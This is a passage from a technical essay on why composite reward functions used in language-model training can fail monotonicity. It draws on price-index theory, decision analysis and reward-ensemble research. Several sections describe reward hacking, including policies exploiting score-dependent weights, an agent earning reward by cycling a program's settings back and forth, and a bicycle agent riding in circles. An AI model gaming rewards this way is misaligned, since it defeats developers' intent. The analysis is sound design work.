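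With two indicators a and b, the formula simplifies to 2ab/(a + b), the harmonic mean, which is monotone. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues say the index behaves similarly with more indicators. That is true for countries whose indicators are fairly balanced, but in the ten-indicator example the same cut lowers the harmonic mean from 73.4 to 73.0 but raises the AMPI.

The formula also fails easily on ordinary reward scores, though the narrow 70–130 scale makes this hard to see. Three components at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 give an index of 0.20, and lowering the 0.8 to 0.5 raises the index to 0.23.

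Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024), in *A new class of composite indicators*, prove that a family of penalised means has a weaker property, weak monotonicity, which means that adding the same amount to every component never lowers the composite. The family includes the original Mazziotta-Pareto Index, which Italy's statistics office has used and which has the same formula as the AMPI. An equal increase doesn't change the variance, so the mean minus λ times the variance is weakly monotone for any λ. The AMPI is too, because the mean M rises and the penalty S²/M shrinks.

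This is easily mistaken for full monotonicity. An earlier draft (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) wrongly set a single indicator's effect on the penalty to zero, which would have made the index fully monotone.

*Weakly monotone averaging functions* (Wilkin and Beliakov, 2014) introduced weak monotonicity to cover useful averages such as the mode, the most common value. The mode of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 is 3, but if both 1s rise to 2, the mode falls to 2. Wilkin and Beliakov accept this behaviour in image processing, where one pixel much brighter than its neighbours may be noise, but they say that a rise in one criterion in a decision should not lower the overall score. Weak monotonicity offers little protection in training, since an update will rarely improve every component by the same amount.

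### Products with negative factors

A product of rewards works as intended only if no factor is negative. The derivative of r₁ × r₂ with respect to r₁ is r₂, so when r₂ is negative, improving r₁ lowers the product. If r₂ is −0.8, lowering r₁ from 0.5 to −0.5 raises the product from −0.4 to 0.4. The response with two negative scores then beats one that scores 0.5 and 0.6, whose product is 0.3.

Negative scores are common in training. A reward model trained on comparisons can output any number, and group normalisation centres scores on zero, so some responses score below zero unless all the scores are equal. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues note that the geometric mean, the root of a product, needs strictly positive scores.

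Discounts can have the same fault. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives greater smoothness and numerical stability as reasons for using a reciprocal discount instead of a subtracted penalty. The simplest such discount would divide the estimated value by 1 plus the uncertainty. With an uncertainty of 1, it would lower a value of 2 to 1, as intended, but raise a value of −2 to −1, so uncertainty would improve a bad response's score. The AMPI formula would also reward unevenness if the mean were negative, though its 70–130 scale rules this out.

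One remedy is to replace negative scores with zero before multiplying. The product is then monotone, though not strictly.

### Clipping and thresholds

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit. If a developer clips correctness at 0.8, a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 does not change the reward, so the rule is still monotone but not strictly. Lowering correctness within this flat region does not raise the reward by itself, but a policy will give up correctness there for even a small gain in another component. Suppose a response moves from 1.0 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity to 0.8 and 0.3. The plain sum falls from 1.2 to 1.1, but the sum with clipped correctness rises from 1.0 to 1.1.

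A threshold makes the reward flat on either side of it. With a pass mark of 0.5, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 get the same reward, and so do 0.6 and 1.0. da Silva Vieira and colleagues discuss setting an indicator to zero when it misses a minimum. In a geometric mean, that zero makes the whole score zero, while in an ordinary average other indicators can make up for it. They also warn that excluding a country from a ranking for missing the minimum encourages deliberate failure. Similarly, discarding responses that fail a check during training would let a policy avoid a low score by failing the check.

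The standard repair for the variance penalty is a form of clipping. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) explains that the repaired score is the highest original score an investor could reach by setting some of the payoff aside. For the investment that pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, the best choice is to cut the top two payoffs to 2.5, which raises the score from 1.25 to 1.625. This increase of 0.375 is the largest possible from only lowering payoffs.

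Cutting the payoffs of 1, 2, 3 or 5 in the same way gives the same result, so the two investments get the same repaired score. Wang and colleagues fix this by ensuring that each extra unit of payoff adds at least a set minimum to the score.

### When disagreement signals error

The case for penalising spread is strongest when all the scores estimate one quantity. If four judges give a response 0 and a fifth gives it 1, the fifth has probably made a mistake, and a policy optimised for high scores will tend to produce responses that cause such mistakes.

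In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this idea with a large reward model as the ground truth. The researchers used its judgements to train five much smaller reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimised a language model for the mean of the five scores, for the minimum, or for the mean minus λ times the variance.

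One method generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the one with the highest score. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually lowered the large model's scores for the chosen responses, but selecting by the minimum or the penalised mean did not. All three rules did better than a single small reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With reinforcement learning, the other method, the two cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. With a single reward model, removing the problem required a KL penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably hurt performance. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when training maximised their mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty.

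These experiments provide less evidence about what happens when monotonicity fails. The selection runs used λ = 0.5 and the variance measurement used λ = 0.1, so one reward model's score had to exceed the mean by 1 or 5 reward units, respectively, before raising it further would lower the combined reward. At λ = 0.1, this probably happened rarely.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived the penalty from a general principle. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one. The adversary minimizes the mean reward plus a term that grows with the size of the change, and the lowest value of this sum is the soft minimum. Its coefficient α is negative and moves towards zero as the added term is given more weight. If the believed distribution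 is normal, the soft minimum equals the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = −α/2.

The soft minimum is itself monotone, so the bell-curve approximation causes the failure. The table shows the scores that several rules give a response with 0 on four components and x on the fifth. The penalty uses λ = 1, and the "guaranteed minimum" is half of what an extra unit adds to the plain mean.

| Rule | x = 0.3 | x = 0.625 | x = 1 |
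|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.060 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| Mean minus variance, repaired by clipping | 0.046 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Mean minus variance, repaired with a guaranteed minimum | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.116 |
| Soft minimum, α = −2 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
| Minimum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the approximation for small ensembles. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%, and finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. There is also an argument for letting the composite fall. If errors are symmetric, one very high score suggests that all the reward models are noisier than they seemed, so the true quality could be well below the mean. But this argument relies heavily on five scores and an assumed bell curve.

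The suggested default for λ makes the problem worse. It is 1 divided by twice the weight of the KL penalty, although the two need not be tied together. The 2023 experiments used a KL weight of 0.01, which would make λ 50. Any reward model's score more than about 0.01 above the mean would then count against the response.

Disagreement also misses some errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part shared by all judges and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the separate parts, and disagreement measures only those parts. They prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the shared error, because a response that every judge overrates can get the same scores as one that deserves them. The five reward models in the 2023 experiments learned from the same labels, including the flipped ones, so they could easily share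 errors.

Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and an uncertainty penalty picked one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. This was a weak test because the small model that wrote the answers got only 3% right.

### Components that measure different things

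The argument from noise does not apply to components such as correctness and brevity. A response that scores 1.0 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity is correct and long, and the gap between the scores is not evidence that either score is wrong. Making an answer more correct improves it, whatever its length.

da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe a distinction from measurement theory that helps to separate the two cases. Reflective indicators are all signs of one underlying quantity, so removing one loses some precision but leaves the subject unchanged. Formative indicators define the subject between them, so removing one changes what the score measures. Five reward models trained on the same preferences are reflective, while correctness, brevity and safety are formative. A rubric may contain both kinds, for example three criteria that all check factual accuracy and a fourth on tone.

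The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' derivation has a sensible counterpart for formative components. A developer who is unsure how much each component matters could score a response under the least favourable weights, with a penalty on weights that are far from equal. The soft minimum does this with weights that are always positive. The variance penalty also has this form, as Wang and colleagues' equations show, but its adversary may choose negative weights. For the response that scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 with λ = 1, the least favourable weights are 0.28 on each failed component and −0.12 on the perfect one. The negative weight counts success on the fifth component against the response, which uncertainty about that component's importance does not justify.

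Another defence of the penalty is that components should be balanced. Mazziotta and Pareto (2018) designed their index for indicators that cannot substitute for one another, so it penalises uneven profiles. This is a good reason to give less credit for improving a component that is already strong, but not to lower the overall score when it improves. The soft minimum and, for positive scores, the harmonic mean favour balance while still rewarding every improvement.

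For a mixed rubric, a developer could penalise disagreement among criteria that check the same thing, with λ small enough that the penalised score stays monotone. The developer could then combine the scores with a soft minimum. Disagreement among three accuracy checks would lower the accuracy score, but a gap between accuracy and tone would not be treated as measurement error.

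## What price-index theory shows about moving weights and cycles

The variance penalty, the negative factor and the Mazziotta-Pareto formula all fail because of how they combine the components. A weighted average with no negative weights can also fail if its weights depend on the scores. Economists who measure inflation have studied this problem for over a century, because a good's share of household spending depends on its price.

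A price index combines many price changes over a period, such as a 10% rise for bread and a 20% fall for phones, into one figure for the change in the price level. Economists compare the many possible formulas by listing properties a good index should have and checking which formulas have them.

### Tests for a price index

Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, lists 20 such tests and discusses circularity separately. Four properties matter for rewards:

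- Monotonicity: if one of this year's prices is higher and nothing else changes, the index is higher.
- Unit invariance: pricing milk by the pint instead of the litre leaves the index alone.
- Time reversal: the index from year 0 to year 1 is the reciprocal of the index from year 1 to year 0. If prices rise by a factor of 1.25, the index for the way back must be 0.8.
- Circularity: the index from year 0 to year 2 equals the index from year 0 to year 1 times the index from year 1 to year 2.

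In 1896 the Dutch economist Nicolaas Pierson found that common price-index formulas failed the time reversal test, and he was so upset that he proposed giving up index numbers altogether.

The Laspeyres index is the cost of the basket of goods people bought in year 0 at year 1 prices, divided by its cost at year 0 prices. The Paasche index does the same with the year 1 basket, and the Fisher index is the square root of the product of the two. The Törnqvist index raises each good's price ratio to the power of the good's average share of spending in the two years, then multiplies the results. The Sato-Vartia index has the same form but averages the shares differently.

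| Formula | Monotone | Unit-invariant | Time reversal | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fisher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Törnqvist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sato-Vartia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean with constant weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Fisher index is the only formula that passes all 20 of Diewert's tests. The Laspeyres index fails three, all reversal tests, while the Törnqvist index fails nine, including all four monotonicity tests. The economist Bert Balk had ranked the Sato-Vartia index alongside the Fisher index, but Reinsdorf and Dorfman showed in *The Sato‐Vartia Index and the Monotonicity Axiom* that the Sato-Vartia index is not monotone, as Diewert (1999) reports in *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons*.

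The Törnqvist index can be lower when a year-1 price is higher. Suppose a gadget takes 1% of spending in year 0. By year 1 its price has fallen from 1 to 0.05, and people buy so many that it takes half of all spending. No other price changes. The gadget's average share is 25.5%, so the index is 0.05 to the power 0.255, or 0.466. If the gadget had cost 0.10 in year 1 and people had bought the same quantities, it would have taken two thirds of spending. Its average share would have been 33.8% and the index 0.459. The index is lower in the second case because the higher price puts more weight on a good whose price has fallen sharply.

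Differentiating the Törnqvist formula shows that a small price rise can lower the index only if the good's price ratio is below about 37% of the average ratio, which takes an extreme price change. Diewert notes that the Törnqvist and Fisher indices stay close together when prices and quantities follow smooth trends.

An index can be monotone even when its weights move. The Paasche index is an average of price ratios weighted by this year's spending shares, which change with this year's prices. But the formula simplifies to the cost of a fixed basket, which rises whenever a price rises.

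Diewert also gives a different list of 17 tests, which hold spending on each good fixed when its price changes, rather than holding its quantity fixed. The Törnqvist index is the only formula that passes all 17, including monotonicity. The index is therefore monotone only when its weights stay fixed during the comparison.

### Weights computed from the scores

Data-dependent weights are the equivalent in a reward function. A developer might want training to concentrate on whatever the model does worst, and so give more weight to components with low scores. If component i then rises slightly, the composite changes at a rate of

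wᵢ + Σⱼ rⱼ × (rate of change of wⱼ)

The first term is the ordinary benefit of a better score. The rest comes from reweighting and is negative when weight moves from high-scoring components to low-scoring ones.

Suppose each component's weight is proportional to 1 minus its score, and the weights sum to 1. In the table, brevity stays at 0.5 while correctness varies.

| Correctness | Weight on correctness | Weight on brevity | Composite |
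|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.567 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

Cutting correctness from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the composite from 0.567 to 0.575. A perfectly correct response scores no better than a half-correct one, because a perfect correctness score reduces the weight on correctness to zero. In general, raising a component lowers this composite once the component's score is more than halfway from the composite to 1.

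Mathematicians call averages of this kind mixture functions. *Bounded Generalized Mixture Functions* (2018) notes that they are not always monotone and cites conditions under which they are. Wilkin and Beliakov give conditions for weak monotonicity, which requires only that the average not fall when every score rises by the same amount. The example is weakly monotone with two components but may not be with three. For instance, raising scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 by 0.05 each lowers the average from 0.575 to 0.55.

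### Weights shared by a whole population

Weights can also be calculated from a whole group's scores and applied to every member. Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky (2021) study this case in *Endogenous Weights and Multidimensional Poverty*, using indices that record whether each person lacks certain things, such as clean water or schooling. A person's poverty score is the sum of the weights on the things they lack, and society's score is the average of everyone's scores.

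One of the weighting schemes they mention makes each weight proportional to the share of people who do not lack the item, so rare deprivations count for more. With two items, society's score follows the same formula as the reward example. If 90% of people lack one item and 50% lack the other, the poverty score is 0.567. If the first figure falls to 70% and the second stays the same, the score rises to 0.575, even though fewer people lack the first item.

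Dutta and colleagues prove that when one person becomes worse off, society's score can move in either direction, but that person's own score never improves. Suppose Ana loses access to clean water. Her poverty score gains the new weight on water. Her other deprivations may lose weight, but by no more than the rise in the weight on water, which is smaller than the new weight itself, so her score goes up. Society's score can still improve because of changes in other people's scores. If the weight on water falls, people who already lacked water get lower poverty scores although nothing in their lives has changed, and there may be enough of them to outweigh the increase in Ana's score.

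To see whether this happens with real data, Dutta and colleagues used household surveys covering 108,093 people in Ecuador and 17,465 in Uganda, with ten indicators. They simulated worsening nutrition by marking 5% of the adequately nourished people as deprived, then 10%, and so on up to 95%. They compared fixed weights with two data-dependent schemes. One used the negative logarithm of the share deprived, which gives more weight to rare deprivations. The other used principal component analysis, which gives more weight to indicators that correlate strongly with the rest.

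With fixed weights, measured poverty rose at every step. With logarithmic weights, measured poverty in Ecuador was lower at every step from 40% onwards than at 35%, and in Uganda it was lower at every step from 55% onwards than at 50%. With principal component weights, it fell below its 40% level at some later steps in Ecuador and below its 70% level at some later steps in Uganda. The logarithmic weight on nutrition in Ecuador fell from 0.061 at the start to 0.019 at the halfway point and 0.001 at the end, so malnutrition counted for almost nothing in the index as it became nearly universal.

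Dutta and colleagues call the violations widespread, and they also found them when they simulated worse access to water and electricity. But these simulations make hypothetical changes to real survey data, and in the nutrition runs the declines described above came only after at least a third of the well-nourished population had become deprived. In 100 further runs on artificial data, the logarithmic weights produced violations every time once about 65% of the people without a given deprivation had acquired it. Principal component weights produced them in about half of the runs at high levels of deprivation.

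One remedy is to compute the weights from one dataset and keep them for all later comparisons. This restores monotonicity, but Dutta and colleagues point out that choosing the dataset is hardly less arbitrary than choosing the weights directly.

When two groups each have their own weights, the group that is lower on every component can still get the higher total. Hill (2004) proposed the axiom that if every price rises more in country A than in country B, A's index must be higher, and found that all the main weighted price formulas violate it. Hill considers this a worry only for elementary indices, the basic ones that statisticians compute before weighting by spending. For rewards, the violation matters whenever someone compares totals from batches with different weights. For example, a response that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.58 in a batch with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A response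 that scores 0.4 and 0.8, worse on both components, gets 0.72 in a batch with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

### Whether a learner can exploit moving weights

If each response's weights come from its own scores, a policy can exploit the monotonicity failure directly. A response that scores 0.7 on correctness earns a higher reward than an otherwise identical one that scores 0.9, and training reinforces the less correct response.

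When weights come from batch averages, the trainer usually computes them and then freezes them for the next update. Suppose average correctness is 0.9 and average brevity is 0.5, so the weights are 1/6 and 5/6. These weights apply to every response in the batch, so if two responses differ only in correctness, the more correct one gets a higher reward. With the weights frozen, the composite rises at a rate of 0.17 as average correctness improves. If the weights also moved, it would fall at a rate of 0.39. A gradient step that treats the weights as constants follows the positive rate, so lowering correctness alone does not increase the reward it optimizes.

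The reported composite can still fall while the policy improves, which matters when developers select among policies. They may save a copy of the model every few hundred updates, or train several versions with different settings, and keep the one with the highest reported composite. If each composite uses weights from that copy's own batch, a copy averaging 0.7 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity scores 0.575 and is chosen over one averaging 0.9 and 0.5. Selection across many updates can therefore reward a decline that no single update would. Scoring all the copies with the same weights prevents this.

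Frozen weights can also make a policy cycle when it has to trade one component for another. Suppose shortening its answers moves the policy's averages from (0.9, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.55). At weights of 1/6 and 5/6, this raises the composite by 0.008. The trainer then recomputes the weights as 0.4 and 0.6, and going back to the longer answers raises the composite by 0.05. The policy is back where it started, although each move raised the composite at the weights in force at the time.

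This happens only if the policy makes large moves between weight updates. If the policy can trade at the same rate in small steps and the trainer recomputes the weights after each one, it settles at a correctness of about 0.88, where trading in either direction gains no reward. Arithmetic alone cannot determine which of these happens when a trainer adjusts a language model's reward weights during training.

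### Paying for progress

An agent that works in many steps can gain reward by cycling through the same states, even if nobody recomputes the weights. Suppose an agent is tuning a program, and its reward after each change is the average relative improvement in two measures, requests handled per second and tests passed.

The program starts at 10 requests per second and 40 tests passed. The agent makes a change that brings it to 20 requests per second and 20 tests passed. Throughput has risen by 100% and tests passed have fallen by 50%, so the agent earns (1.0 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. It then undoes the change. Throughput falls by 50%, tests passed rise by 100%, and the agent earns another 0.25. It can repeat this for as long as it runs, earning 0.5 per round trip without improving the program.

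This reward is strictly monotone at every step, since a higher value of either measure always earns more, and it doesn't depend on the units. But its weights still change, because it divides each change in a measure by the measure's current level. An extra request per second is worth 0.05 when the program handles 10 and only 0.025 when it handles 20. The agent therefore earns more by raising a measure from a low level than it loses by lowering it back. This happens even with a single measure, where doubling it earns 1 and halving it loses 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

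The same average has long been used as a price index. The IMF's *Axiomatic and Stochastic Approaches to Index Number Theory* traces the plain average of price ratios to Carli, who published it in 1764, and the geometric average to Jevons in the 1860s. If two prices go from 10 and 40 to 20 and 20, Carli's index is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, and it is 1.25 again when the prices return to 10 and 40. The time reversal test requires the product of these two figures to be 1, but it is 1.56. After ten round trips, multiplying the yearly figures together shows prices rising about 87-fold although they are back where they began, an error economists call chain drift.

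Time reversal removes the profit from going somewhere and straight back, but longer loops may still pay. The Fisher index passes time reversal and fails circularity, as a loop with three stages shows:

| Stage | Prices of two goods | Quantities bought | Fisher index from previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | – |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 3 | 1.48 |
| Back to start | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.73 |

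The product is 1.08, so the chained index shows 8% inflation although every price has returned to its starting value. People bought a lot of the first good just before its price doubled and little just before the price fell back, so the rise counted for more than the fall. An agent that can influence its own weights could gain in the same way, by improving a component while its weight is high and letting it get worse while its weight is low.

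Diewert shows that few formulas avoid this. Suppose an index is positive, continuous, unit-invariant and monotone in current prices, equals 1 when no price has changed, and doubles when all current prices double. If it is also circular, it must be a geometric mean of the price ratios with constant weights. Economists rarely accept this for a full price index, because constant weights become outdated as spending patterns change. Developers have less reason to object, because they choose a reward's weights to express what they want, which need not change as the model learns.

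Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into a reward for progress:

Σᵢ aᵢ × log(new value of i / old value of i)

Each term is the logarithm of the new value minus the logarithm of the old one, so the logarithms cancel over any loop. In the tuning example with equal weights, the outward change scores ½ log 2 + ½ log ½ = 0, and so does the return. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the outward change scores 0.28 and the return scores −0.28.

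### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has a more general version of this result. Developers often add rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

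Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and gave a form that avoids them. The developer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, and pays the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, show that over T steps these payments add up to

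γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

In the discounted sum of the added rewards, the terms for the states between the first and the last cancel. If the agent runs forever, γ is below 1 and the potential Φ is bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The total then depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so the added rewards cannot change which policies are best. If a run ends after finitely many steps, the term for the final state remains, and developers can remove it by giving every final state a potential of zero.

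With γ = 1, the logarithmic reward has this form, with Φ equal to the weighted sum of the logarithms. With discounting, the factor γ in the formula is essential. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 0 in one state and 1 in another. Without the factor, an agent that moves from the first state to the second and back gains 1, then loses 1 a step later. The loss is discounted to 0.9, so the round trip has a net gain of 0.1. With the factor, the agent gains 0.9 and the later loss of 1 is still discounted to 0.9, so the net gain is zero.

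Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward preserves the best policies in every environment. Jenner and colleagues extended the result to cases where the developer knows some moves are impossible, provided the agent can choose among the moves that remain. They compare shaping rewards to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route.

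A shaping reward that preserves the best policies cannot add a new goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping may speed up learning, but if brevity is one of the developer's goals, the main reward must also include it.

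Developers who want to reward progress towards several goals can reward the change in a single fixed composite score. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final composite minus the starting one, so loops give no net reward and the agent does best by finishing with the highest composite it can reach. But the composite may still not be monotone in its components. If it is the mean minus a large variance penalty, the agent can't gain from a loop, but it may gain by making its best component worse and leaving it that way.

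## Scores that depend on what else is being compared

Normalising each reward component within a group can cause rank reversal, where adding a third response changes the order of the other two. Decision analysts have argued about rank reversal since 1983, because many of their scoring methods also rescale each component using the scores of the options being compared.

### How a copy can change the winner

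In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a decision-maker compares options in pairs on each criterion, judging, for example, that one is nine times as good as another. The method turns these ratios into scores that add up to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results for each option.

In 1983 Belton and Gear published an example with three equally weighted criteria. The table gives the judged ratios, then the AHP scores before and after an exact copy of option Y is added.

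| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of Y | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

Y wins at first, but X wins once the copy is added. The copy raises the total on criterion 1, where Y is strong, from 11 to 20, so each point on that criterion loses 45% of its value. On criterion 2, where X is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12. Dividing by the totals has therefore changed how much a point on one criterion is worth relative to a point on the other, although the stated weights are still equal.

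Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of the total. A copy cannot raise the highest score, so Y keeps its lead of 0.70 to 0.67. Saaty and Vargas replied in 1984 that this version can also reverse ranks. For example, if a new option is twice as good as Y on criterion 1, every old score on that criterion halves and X leads by 0.65 to 0.54. Belton and Gear answered that the weights must change along with the scale. If criterion 1 gets twice the weight of each of the others, Y is ahead again. By 2015 the dispute had produced at least 130 journal articles.

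### Ranges and ideal points

Min-max rescaling replaces each score with (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest), so every component runs from 0 to 1. A single extreme option can stretch a component's range and shrink the rescaled differences between the other options.

TOPSIS, another popular method, ranks options by their distance from an ideal. It divides each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores on that component. It then constructs an ideal option from the best score on each component and an anti-ideal from the worst. If S⁺ is an option's distance from the ideal and S⁻ its distance from the anti-ideal, its score is

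C = S⁻ / (S⁺ + S⁻)

Other options affect this score through both the divisor and the two reference points.

Suppose option A scores (1, 0) on two equally weighted components and option B scores (0, 0.8). The table compares A and B when a third option scores (3, 0) and when it scores (0, 3).

| Rule | A, with (3, 0) | B, with (3, 0) | A, with (0, 3) | B, with (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
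| Sum of shares of the total, as in AHP | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Sum after min-max rescaling | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| TOPSIS | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Only the raw sum ranks A and B the same way in both cases. Under the other three rules, A and B tie without a third option, so the third option alone determines which wins. Fixing the ranges and reference points in advance removes this dependence.

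Someone still has to choose the fixed ranges, and that choice affects the ranking. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two public indices without changing the data or the official weights. One of them, the Environmental Performance Index, ranks 180 countries on 40 indicators. Its biodiversity habitat indicator had thresholds of 0 and 1, although the countries' values ran only from 0.252 to 0.786. Moving the thresholds to those two values made some countries rise or fall by up to four places in the overall ranking. Narrowing the range from 1 to 0.534 has the same effect on differences between countries as multiplying the indicator's weight by about 1.9.

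The European Union's Digital Economy and Society Index includes the percentage of firms that use AI. The upper threshold for this indicator was 75%, but the highest value, Denmark's, was 24%. When Kelemen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 39%, Denmark overtook Finland for first place. They also searched for the thresholds that would change the ranking most, which moved Belgium from 16th to 21st.

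With fixed thresholds, this kind of change in the effective weights happens only when someone revises the index. Some indicators in the environmental index instead take their thresholds from the best- and worst-performing countries, so adding a country with an extreme value can change the effective weights without anyone deciding to.

### When a new option carries information

In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* (around 1991), Saaty argues that some rank reversals are reasonable. He repeats a story from Luce and Raiffa about a man in an unfamiliar restaurant who can have salmon or steak. The man would order steak in a first-rate restaurant, but he doubts this one and chooses salmon. The waiter then says they also have snails and frogs' legs. The man hates both, but he switches to steak because he thinks only good restaurants serve them.

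In another example, from Corbin and Marley, a woman likes two hats equally until the shop assistant finds a duplicate of one of them. She then prefers the other, because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty calculates scores for this example with a weight of 0.4 on style and 0.6 on rareness, but starts from a slight preference for the hat that turns out to have a duplicate. That hat scores 0.60 against 0.40 for the other at first, and 0.24 against 0.51 after the duplicate is found.

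Utility theory can explain both stories without abandoning independence of other options. The snails changed the man's estimate of the steak, and the duplicate made one hat less rare. In each case an existing option's score on some criterion changed, and a rule with fixed scales would also respond to that change. In Saaty's calculation, the reversal comes entirely from the new judgements of rareness. If the hats were still equally rare, the original favourite would keep its lead in AHP, by 0.37 to 0.26.

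Adding the copy of Y in Belton and Gear's example is different because it changes no judgement about X or Y. Dyer, a critic whom Saaty quotes, called AHP rankings "arbitrary" and proposed tying both the weights and the scores to the same range of values. Saaty accepts that rank should be preserved when the decision-maker has fixed standards and weights set in advance. He defends relative scoring for people who lack such standards and for cases where scarcity matters.

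The graders in a reward function normally apply fixed standards, so a correct answer does not become less correct because the model also produced a better one. Rewards for diversity are an exception, because a duplicate is worth less when the goal is a varied set of answers.

### Normalising the sum or the components

GRPO, the training algorithm that scores each response against its group, can normalise several rewards in two ways. If it adds the components first, two responses i and j with totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ have advantages that differ by

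Aᵢ − Aⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / std(R)

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, describe the group-normalized advantage as monotone in the reward within a fixed group. The standard deviation is positive, so the rest of the group cannot reverse the order of two responses.

Summing first has a different weakness, which is that the component with the largest spread dominates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when components are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a component and the advantage equals that component's share of the total standard deviation. For two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method therefore standardises each component before adding:

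Aᵢ = Σₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Here rₖᵢ is response i's score on component k, and the mean and standard deviation are of component k's scores within the group. Both correlations become 0.71.

GDPO uses the same standardised scores but lets the developer weight them:

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ × (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

Its final rescaling over the whole training batch does not affect the order.

Under either formula, one point on component k is worth wₖ / std(rₖ), with wₖ = 1 in MO-GRPO. The group's standard deviation plays the same role as the total in AHP and the range in min-max rescaling. Applying the formula to responses with the same scores as options A and B gives:

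| Third response | Std of component 1 | Std of component 2 | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.25 | 0.38 | −0.97 | 0.35 |
| (0, 3) | 0.47 | 1.27 | 0.42 | −1.08 |

With (3, 0) in the group, dividing each lead by its component's standard deviation turns A's lead of 1 on component 1 into 1/1.25 = 0.80 and B's lead of 0.8 on component 2 into 0.8/0.38 = 2.12, so B ranks higher. With (0, 3) instead, the leads become 2.12 and 0.63, so A ranks higher. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n. Dividing by n − 1 shrinks every advantage by the same factor.

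Ichihara and colleagues also prove that changing a component's units, by multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, does not change how their method ranks responses. With a summed reward, marking correctness out of 10 instead of out of 1 can change the ranking. The proof does not cover adding or replacing a response.

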